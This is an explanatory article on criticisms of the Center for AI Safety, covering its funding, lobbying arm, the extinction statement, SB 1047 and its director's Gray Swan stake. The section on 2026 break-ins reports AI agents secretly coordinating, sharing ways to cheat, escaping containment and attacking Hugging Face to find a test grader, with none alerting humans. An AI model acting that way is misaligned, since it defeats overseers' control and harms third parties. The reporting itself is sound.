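# Criticisms of the Center for AI Safety and its responses

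## What the Center for AI Safety does and who pays for it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that works to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It does research, gives outside researchers training and computing power, and presses governments and the public to take the risks seriously. Its director is Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher. CAIS is best known for the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about human extinction that it published in May 2023 with the signatures of several hundred academics and industry leaders.

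### Origins and size

Hendrycks came to the subject through machine learning. As a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, he studied how reliably models behave on data unlike their training data. He also built benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. He founded CAIS after finishing his doctorate, according to a 2023 TIME profile. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a summary of the organisation's tax filings, dates the founding to April 2022 and lists Oliver Zhang as co-founder. In 2023, while still running CAIS, Hendrycks also became safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

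In its first, partial year, CAIS had five employees and spent $816,760. TIME reported more than a dozen staff in 2023, and an undated profile on the jobs site Built In SF, *Center for AI Safety*, lists 25. In 2024, the latest year with a published budget, CAIS took in $10.2 million and spent about $7.2 million, according to *Center for AI Safety Inc* on Impala, another nonprofit database.

Those numbers probably understate the present organisation, which expanded in 2026. In June it announced that Devin Kim, who had built training tools for xAI's Grok models, would be its president, and it announced a Washington offshoot called the Frontier Security Institute (*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). The institute's job is to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress buy, test and govern advanced AI. Its head, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the US Navy and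 later advised the Secretary of Defense on China. The move fits Hendrycks's remark to TIME three years earlier that the most dangerous competition would be between militaries and that the companies were "potentially a bit of a distraction". The same month CAIS hired a former Google executive to run operations and a head of public engagement to explain its research to people outside the technical community (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

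### Research, field-building and advocacy

CAIS divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy. In its newsletter *AISN #28* (2023), it argued that neither research nor regulation is enough alone, and that society needs both quickly because nobody knows how fast AI will progress.

The research is mostly technical. CAIS works on removing hazardous knowledge from AI models so that users cannot get dangerous instructions from them. It also makes benchmarks, and in 2026 it was developing work on AI wellbeing and on political manipulation by AI.

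"Field-building" means getting more people to work on AI safety and giving them what they need to do it. The most expensive part is a computing cluster. Training and running large models takes specialised chips that universities often cannot afford. CAIS reasons that this keeps many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work, so it lends them the hardware. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, an early description, lists 256 A100 chips, a type of Nvidia processor common in AI training, and staff to help users. Access is free, but applicants must work on the safety of machine-learning systems or show why their work matters for safety.

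The cluster cost $2.8 million in 2023, according to the tax filing as reproduced by Impala. More than 200 researchers used it for 63 projects, at roughly $44,000 a project, and for 36 papers that were published or under review. In surveys, 70% of users told CAIS that their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had sped up their work considerably. People who get an expensive service free have good reason to praise it, so the surveys are weak evidence of how much difference the cluster made.

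The rest of the field-building cost $1.2 million in 2023. CAIS put 291 students through a technical course, brought 25 legal scholars and policy researchers into a group on AI safety and law, worked on a textbook, and ran a fellowship for philosophers. It also ran a 2022 competition on detecting "trojans" (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model to change its behaviour), which drew over 1,200 submissions from 70 teams. A later competition, SafeBench, offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page. On the same page, CAIS invited the public to submit questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of problems too hard for current AI systems.

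The center's advocacy includes the Statement on AI Risk, its newsletter and advice to policymakers. A different organisation does most of the work of getting particular bills passed.

### The separate lobbying body

CAIS lobbies through the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the CAIS Action Fund), which dates from July 2023. The two bodies are separate because of American tax law. CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the law allows it only a limited amount of lobbying. The Action Fund is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4). It can make lobbying its main activity, but donations to it are not deductible. Many American advocacy groups pair the two forms.

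The Action Fund took in $718,870 in 2023 and spent $139,139, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. In 2024, according to the filing reproduced by the nonprofit-data site Siviq, it had four employees, took in $3,577,153 and spent $2,394,762. That spending included $501,237 in fees to lobbyists and $476,914 in legal fees. The fund co-sponsored one state bill that year, California's SB 1047. For 2025, Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists about $420,000 in federal lobbying alone, though the site's own check could not confirm the figure.

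Hendrycks leads both the Center and the Action Fund, which are legally separate and keep separate accounts. The Action Fund's 2024 filing lists him as its unpaid president, working about five hours a week. The fund's board had two voting members, one of them independent.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has described its purpose in more than one way. In its 2024 filing, it committed to promoting policies that reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. Its website puts American leadership in AI and protection against national-security threats first, and its priorities include US chip manufacturing, secure computing hardware, and preventing malicious use.

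The Action Fund's donors are mostly unknown. A 501(c)(4) does not have to name its donors, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* explains about another AI safety group, and the public copy of the Action Fund's filing does not show the names. CAIS does not have to name its donors either. Outsiders can trace a good part of its money only because foundations and other charities report their grants.

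### Effective altruism

Much of the traceable money comes from donors with links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its members compare causes by the size of the problem, how much an extra dollar would achieve, and how few other people already fund them. Many therefore favor global health, particularly malaria nets. Others prioritize AI risk, partly because hardly anyone else funded work on it for a long time. They also reason that if AI could kill everyone, cutting the chance of that by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people now alive, and vastly more if future generations count. This argument depends heavily on estimating such small changes in probability, and people both inside and outside the movement dispute whether anyone can.

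### The Open Philanthropy grants

The largest donor on record is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and the couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of them. Both names appear in lists of CAIS's donors, so adding their amounts together counts the same money twice.

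The Center for AI Safety received four grants. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) covers the first, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) covers the second. Good Ventures also lists the third, and Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) covers the fourth.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support | $5,160,000 |
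| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop, competition prizes | $6,593,000 |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support | $10,618,729 |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support ("exit grant") | $12,485,288 |

Most of the disagreement between published figures comes from when the count stopped. Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS totaled $6.6 million through February 2023, $10.6 million by that summer, and just under $12.5 million in full. Those totals exclude $6.5 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which brings the combined total to about $19 million. Adding FTX's money to only the first two Open Philanthropy grants gives $13.1 million, which could be mistaken for a rounded-up version of Open Philanthropy's full total.

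A foundation pays an exit grant when it plans to stop funding an organisation. Open Philanthropy described this one as roughly a year of operational support, although it was only about a quarter of what CAIS spent in 2024. It is a little uncertain whether the exit was final, because Impala lists Good Ventures among CAIS's donors for 2025. That could be new funding or an older payment listed under the year of a later filing.

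### FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In *Hard Numbers*, Nover calls its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, "a devotee of effective altruism". FTX's charitable Future Fund gave to several AI projects. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* lists $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety nonprofit, but CAIS got far more than either.

The managers of a bankrupt company collect what they can for its creditors, sometimes including gifts the company made before it failed. On October 25, 2023, FTX's estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena against CAIS. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), the estate had traced at least $6.5 million in transfers to CAIS during 2022 and wanted records of the payments and any contracts behind them. The request stopped short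 of demanding the money back, but it was still serious for CAIS, whose total assets at the end of 2022 were $5.9 million. It is unclear whether CAIS returned any of the money.

### Other donors, and the share from effective altruism

Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles donor organisations' filings, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as the next largest donor, with $2.5 million over 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 for safety research in 2024, about 3% of CAIS's income that year. Georgetown University passed on $360,869 as part of a joint project, and Manifold for Charity gave $190,000 for the work on removing hazardous knowledge. Cause IQ also lists $909,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity close to effective altruism that asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their earnings.

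It is hard to tell from several of these names where the money came from. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable run donor-advised funds, in which a person pays money into an account, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends who should get the money. The fund is named in the filings, but the person is not. Some of these donors may be effective altruists, though surely not all are, so any estimate of effective altruists' share of the funding based on public filings is best read as a minimum.

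CAIS reported income of $6,660,060 for 2022. If it booked all of FTX's $6.5 million that year, FTX supplied 98% of its income. The remainder would be too small to include the first Open Philanthropy grant, so that grant, though dated November 2022, could not have counted as income until the following year. Grantable lists it as a 2023 payment.

In 2023 Good Ventures paid CAIS $9,185,729, which was 57% of CAIS's income of about $16 million. The philosophy grant of February 2023 is missing from Grantable's list. If CAIS also received it that year, the share rises to 66%.

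In 2024, CAIS no longer depended on one donor. Its largest grant that year was a little over $1.9 million by Impala's figures, about a fifth of its income. But Grantable can trace only $2.3 million of the $10.2 million CAIS received that year, and these filings don't show how much of the rest came from effective altruists. They do support the narrower claim that EA-linked donors paid for nearly all of CAIS's first year and well over half of its second.

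### The critics

Three groups of critics object to CAIS. The first says that warnings of human extinction are hype or distract from harms that AI is already doing. The second regards CAIS as a front through which wealthy effective altruists steer AI policy. The third, which includes many people who share CAIS's fears about AI, says that its research and its director's company roles have helped the firms it warns about.

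## Critics who call its extinction warnings hype or a distraction

Most people who accuse CAIS of hype are referring to the Statement on AI Risk. The full 22-word statement, released on May 30, 2023, reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, first proposed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as Fung reported in *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of 'extinction' risk* (2023). Hendrycks kept it to one sentence so that people who disagreed about the most likely dangers or the remedies could all sign. A long menu of interventions "dilutes the message", he told the New York Times for Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). He also wanted to bring private worries into the open. According to its preamble, the statement is meant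 partly to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously.

More than 350 people signed the extinction statement at first. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and scientists who study pandemics, nuclear technology and climate. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

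Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had called for a six-month pause in AI development in a letter. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press noted that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign it. The CAIS sentence contained no specific demands of them, and much of the later suspicion comes from how little they committed to by signing it.

### Attention to present harms

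Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) criticized the statement in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also described the workers who label training data, often for low pay, and are sometimes traumatized by the work. They argued that talk of extinction steers regulators away from these harms and toward imaginary scenarios.

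Later evidence has weakened part of these critics' case. They compared chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" with no ability to reason. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal model, each of which solved or substantially advanced a long-standing open problem, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported. But the harms the critics list, such as the jailing of an innocent person after a bad facial-recognition match, don't depend on how intelligent the models are.

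Hendrycks had answered the distraction charge on the day the statement came out. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "yes/and", not "either/or". He added that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks CAIS dismisses present harms.

The argument that society can address both extinction risk and known harms is a weaker answer to Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who anticipated it. Writing in Undark, he granted that society could attend to both in theory, but said that money and attention are finite in practice and noted that CAIS itself asks for a "priority" in its statement. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, all AI researchers and one of them a Google vice president, added in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments pass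 a limited number of laws each year. They thought a focus on extinction would hinder work on known harms, but that work on known harms would not hinder efforts to prevent extinction.

There is little evidence on whether extinction warnings have drawn attention away from AI's present harms. The warnings were louder in 2026 than ever before, yet on July 18 Americans held 142 protests against data centers, largely over electricity bills, noise and water. New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on large new ones. CAIS launched a dashboard that estimates lost wages from AI layoffs in each state. So the warnings clearly haven't ended public attention to present harms. The protests are weaker evidence about less visible problems, such as biased software or wage theft, which might have received more money and more laws if extinction had stayed off the agenda. Bender has not changed her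 mind. In May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were a way of saying "look over here", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

### Extinction as advertising

Calo also wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing": if AI could end the human race, it must be powerful, and a business that fails to adopt it will fall behind. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Richard Seymour similarly argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling the world that their work deserves unprecedented investment.

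The charge of hype fits the companies better than it fits CAIS, which has no model to sell. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport directs his complaint about "doom trolling" at the companies. CAIS did give their chief executives a respectable place to issue the extinction warning. But Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was saying GPT-4 or ChatGPT, the products then on sale, posed such a danger. The warning therefore did little to advertise ChatGPT, though it might have encouraged investment in its successors.

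The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest rebuttal in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that the executives held these fears before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in tech. People have also given up money to warn about the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, at a possible cost of $2 million in shares. Many experts with no company to promote are also worried.

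Alexander supports that last point with a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and drastic loss of human power. Over half of the respondents put the likelihood at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

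These numbers make it very hard to argue that companies invented the fear, but they are weaker evidence about extinction itself. The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the 10% can't be divided between them. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, and people who are good at building AI systems aren't necessarily good at forecasting how those systems will affect civilization. Alexander's claim that outside experts are "just as concerned" as those in companies goes beyond his evidence, because the results he quotes don't compare the two groups. Bender and Hanna would add their objection that industry also funds a good deal of academic AI research.

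A more basic problem is that the rebuttal addresses motives, and Calo never rested his case on bad ones. He wrote that most of the signers he knew of were probably sincere. A sincere warning can still attract investors, so Alexander's case is strong against a conspiracy but much weaker against the idea that fear is good for business. Leigh Phillips took roughly this middle position in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published a day after Seymour's article, arguing that companies do exaggerate but the technology is dangerous anyway.

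### Rules that favor incumbents

Critics also suspect that extinction warnings lead to regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain, but they disagree about how. Calo expected the rules to be too light, and imagined vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs, all far cheaper for the companies than fixing what AI already does to workers and the environment. Elon Musk and the researcher Parker Thayer fear rules so heavy that only rich companies could comply. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives", Musk called the reaction a long-prepared "psy op", as Ough reported in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026). Thayer added that overlapping donor networks fund both the people who spread the warning and the AI firms.

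Musk owns an AI company, which is a reason to discount his view of his competitors' motives, but the worry about heavy rules has better support. Weeks before he signed the CAIS statement, Altman was already backing government licenses for makers of the largest models, and firms with plenty of lawyers can get licenses most easily. Richards and colleagues wrote that limiting the open release of models might stop a dangerous system from spreading but could also make it harder to prevent monopolies. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) read history as showing that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

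The statement itself can't be faulted for bad rules because it proposes none. But CAIS has taken positions since then, and one is directly relevant to this objection. In *AISN #78* it argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, help attackers more than defenders. More than 50 companies had just signed a letter defending such models as a source of competition. If lawmakers banned open-weight models for the reason CAIS gave, the companies that keep their models closed would gain, whatever CAIS intended. Neither "yes/and" nor Alexander's evidence of sincerity answers this objection, so the answer has to come from the details of particular rules.

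### The missing pathway

Even if everyone's motives are good, critics can object that nobody has explained how AI would kill everybody. The week after the statement came out, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who respected many of the signers, asked in *Existential Risk?* for a conversation about realistic risks.

In their essay, Richards and colleagues argue that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that none of these applies to AI. They say machines depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. To do without them, it would need fully automated mines, ships, factories and power plants. Every step toward such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which humans could see the danger and intervene. Richards and colleagues accept that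 extinction is possible and support some research on it, but they deny that it belongs among the world's top priorities.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which CAIS published within weeks of the statement, sorts the pathways into four categories: malicious use, such as engineered pandemics; races between companies or armies; accidents inside organisations; and rogue AIs that escape human control. The races matter most for the argument about checkpoints. A checkpoint protects people only if somebody stops at it, and a company or army that fears losing may automate the next step anyway. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would stop, which depends on politics and competition as much as on the technology.

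Since the *Overview* appeared, critics can no longer fairly say that CAIS names no pathway. The most speculative part of the argument is still the step from catastrophe to extinction. Richards and colleagues readily accept that misused or faulty AI might kill millions, but killing everyone would take a good deal more. They also compare the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. That comparison works only if the probability is tiny. Many of the surveyed researchers put it at 10% or more, which would justify a large effort without assuming an infinite loss.

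### The 2026 break-ins

In 2023, Calo saw no obvious path from the models of the time to an AI that could defeat every attempt to contain it. Events in 2026 showed part of such a path. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were responsible.

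OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in sealed environments, with their guardrails removed. Starting in May, agents that were supposed to be isolated found ways to leave each other messages and share methods of cheating. On July 4 they caused an outage in one of OpenAI's systems. The company revoked the privileges they had gained, patched the system and continued training. Within days the agents had set up another message board, and from there they reached the internet. According to later reports by OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research, they attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the automatic grader that scored their tests. The Center for AI Safety recounted in its newsletter that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part and none alerted a human. Anthropic and Meta then searched their records and found break-ins by their own models.

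The incidents are good evidence for some of CAIS's earlier claims. Capable models pursued goals nobody had given them, escaped environments built to contain them, and worked together to avoid detection. The incidents also slightly weaken the idea of checkpoints. The July 4 outage was a checkpoint that OpenAI noticed, but it intervened and carried on, and the intervention failed. The affair doesn't look much like marketing either, since the victim announced the attack first and OpenAI later delayed the release of a new model.

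The agents' actions are weak evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass tests, the damage was limited, and Hugging Face caught them. They never had to survive without human-run power stations and chip factories, which Richards and colleagues saw as the main obstacle. CAIS argued in *AISN #78* that future models with the same determination and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the agents' actions don't demonstrate it.

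The incidents also revived the complaint about hype in a new form. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a "civilization", at times "giddy with excitement", and the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that they experience nothing at all. Seth may well be right, but his objection applies to Patel's language and hardly at all to the risk, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the intruder feels anything.

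In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin credits the incidents and new warnings from researchers with moving a once-abstract risk to the center of public debate.

### The call for a pause

At the New York Times's DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, hours after he had stopped advising AI companies, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. This went far beyond the 22-word statement. According to Constantin's *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (2026), the plan would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would spend the pause making them more secure and helping to patch critical infrastructure.

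Hendrycks said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He also thought the US midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt, which let politicians in Washington discuss a pause openly. The proposal counts against the view that CAIS warns of extinction to help the big companies, because it would stop those companies from building their next flagship models, although a freeze would also protect whoever is ahead when it begins.

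Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected on the same panel that enforcement would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja had argued the opposite that summer in AI Frontiers, a commentary site that CAIS runs. According to CAIS, they thought existing technology could enforce a slowdown and only political will was missing. How much monitoring a pause would need depends largely on how long it lasts. The largest training runs need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, so inspectors could begin with a limited number of sites. But as training methods improve, smaller clusters of chips will be able to produce equally dangerous models. An indefinite pause would have to cover those too, which would bring the monitoring closer to what Hodak described.

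## Critics who say effective altruist money buys influence over AI policy

Donors linked to effective altruism provided most of CAIS's funding in its first two years. Critics say that such money buys influence over AI policy where voters can't see it. The evidence about who funded CAIS is strong, but it doesn't show that the money changed CAIS's views. It also has no bearing on whether those views are right, though critics often infer from the funding that CAIS was influenced and is therefore wrong.

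### Politico's reporting

Brendan Bordelon of Politico made this charge in autumn 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He described a network that Open Philanthropy had built largely by funding fellows' salaries. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a first group of technology fellows, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit it had effectively created, ran the program. Three senators were leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

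Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks. It gave RAND $15.5 million in spring 2023 and had already given $97 million to a technology center at Georgetown University. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a plan to require companies to get a license before building advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the plan wasn't final. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that licensing would entrench a few leading firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

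Bordelon's best evidence is about disclosure. Horizon's director said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which also promised ideological diversity, said the program would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. That wording later disappeared from Horizon's page. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

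Open Philanthropy replied that it also funded people who didn't share its worries, and that neither it nor its grantees were motivated by profit. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Those answers address greed, but the greater worry is that a donor with no financial interest can still have too much say over which risks a senator's office hears about.

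In the article, Bordelon mentioned CAIS only briefly, writing that it had organised the extinction statement and received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The fellowships, the think-tank grants and the licensing plan belonged to other organisations.

His early 2024 report, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, dealt with CAIS more directly. CAIS and the similarly named Center for AI Policy had both registered lobbyists for the first time in late 2023, and each spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying that quarter. Critics told him that the groups were raising barriers for smaller AI firms and drawing attention away from job losses and discrimination. Nathan Calvin, the CAIS Action Fund's senior policy counsel, answered that AI's risks "remain neglected", which explains why the group lobbies but doesn't answer a question about donors. The most drastic demands in the report,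 such as permits for high-risk systems and a government power to pause projects, came from the Center for AI Policy, though readers could easily attribute them to CAIS.

It is harder to tell how much any of this changed policy. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that officials had been tracking AI risks on their own long before effective altruists got involved, and that anyone who thought officials were being duped was wrong. Officials would be unlikely to admit to being duped, but his account fits the fact that the Pentagon had its own AI center years before CAIS existed.

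### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was making a much larger version of the charge. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

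CAIS is a small part of that picture. Its grants from Open Philanthropy and FTX together come to less than 2% of Weiss-Blatt's billion.

As proof that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including who controls the press, so the gap doesn't show how much effect American philanthropy had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors did spend a billion dollars warning about extinction, those worries suggest that the money had little effect on public opinion.

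Adelstein's reply has since become a little less convincing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make AI safety content since starting a media program the year before. Some videos backed by safety groups left out the direst forecasts and showed existing systems behaving unexpectedly. Safety donors therefore now pay for material that feeds more ordinary worries about AI, though public unease about jobs did not depend much on their funding.

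Critics' totals differ because they count different things. At the end of 2023, Techdirt's *2023* put effective altruist funding for AI existential-risk groups at half a billion dollars. A 2026 report from the Bull Moose Project gave $611 million, but that included donations to political candidates. The report also put the donor network's total spending at $5.9 billion, which is a poor measure of AI spending because Coefficient Giving pays for a great deal of global health work. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's account of the report "deceptive even for them".

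*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), the most recent version of this criticism, adds the allegation of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Groups that share donors and beliefs often say similar things at the same time, though, so similar messages aren't enough to establish a plan.

### Humans First

In 2026, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan right-wing newsletter The Dossier, alleged that CAIS co-founder Oliver Zhang and his CAIS colleague Arunim Agarwal incorporated a group called Humans First in California without mentioning their day jobs. Humans First describes itself as a nonpartisan movement that gives ordinary people a say over AI. It holds town halls and supports state legislation. The article says that the two men set up a companion lobbying body two months after incorporating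 the group, and that the Humans First website does not name its founders. It calls the effort a fake grassroots movement built to win over conservatives.

The Dossier quotes no reply from CAIS or from either of the two. Other coverage supports a minor detail, the newsletter's claim that Joe Allen, formerly a correspondent for Steve Bannon's War Room, went from "co-founder" to "senior fellow". Two versions of one news story describe him differently, with the older title in AIChief and the newer one in The Verge. Humans First is also openly recruiting on the left, since Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes its "Head of Left Coalition". None of this connects Humans First to CAIS. The newsletter is the only source for that link, so it remains an allegation, though public incorporation records could help settle it.

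If this is true, Humans First should have told its supporters, because people who join a movement of "everyday people" would want to know that staff at a well-funded advocacy group had started it. But two employees could found a group without CAIS funding or directing it. The Dossier also calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" without citing any proposal from the group that would restrict speech.

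### SB 1047 and Gray Swan

CAIS came closest to making law with SB 1047, the California bill on the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener first contacted CAIS about regulating AI. CAIS then created the Action Fund. Calvin later said on a podcast that this was partly because CAIS was getting so many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Wiener had published an outline of a bill in mid-2023, and he asked the fund and other groups to co-sponsor it and help fill it in. In California, outside groups that sponsor a bill often help draft it.

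Pirate Wires, a technology publication, claimed that the fund wrote the bill "in all but name". Calvin said the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since a senator can approve every line of a text that somebody else largely drafted. Either way, CAIS had more influence over this bill than anything in Politico's reporting had shown.

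The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The version before lawmakers that July would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

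On July 2, 2024, Hendrycks testified for the bill. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a company that sold tools for testing and securing AI models, launched publicly. Its website listed Hendrycks as co-founder and chief strategy adviser. Pirate Wires argued that he could profit from a market he was helping to create through legislation, and could gain power over the whole sector if his company's tests became the safety standard.

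Hendrycks answered that SB 1047 called for the kind of audit an accounting firm does, which checks whether a company did what it promised. He said that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that he wasn't involved in any effort to do so. But Gray Swan could still have gained from the bill without auditing anyone. As Pirate Wires pointed out, a developer would need test results to show its auditor, and Gray Swan sold a testing tool called Shade. The gain might have been modest, because few developers spend $100 million on a model and those that do were already testing for safety, though these potential customers are also very rich.

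Soon afterward Hendrycks said he would give up his equity in Gray Swan and stay on as an unpaid adviser. He challenged the bill's venture capitalist opponents to divest too. The challenge was fair, since they had much more money at stake in AI companies.

Divesting removed most of Hendrycks's financial conflict of interest, but only from then on. His company, Gray Swan, was in stealth while he was defending the bill in public, so lawmakers who listened to him on July 2 had no easy way to learn of his interest unless he told them. He also remained tied to a firm whose tools might have shaped safety standards, so Pirate Wires's criticism about power still applied after he divested, though its criticism about money mostly did not. His failure was not announcing the stake before he testified. There is much less reason to think the stake explains his support for the bill, since he had been warning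 about AI risk for years before Gray Swan had anything to sell.

The legislature passed SB 1047, CAIS's most important bill, in August, after amendments that dropped the new agency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, so any influence effective altruist money had bought in California wasn't enough to get it signed. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill.

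### Hendrycks and effective altruism

The wiki biography *Dan Hendrycks* says that Hendrycks denies being an advocate for effective altruism but credits 80,000 Hours, a career-advice program linked to the movement, for his focus on AI safety. Given this and the early grants to CAIS, critics see him as disowning the people who made his career.

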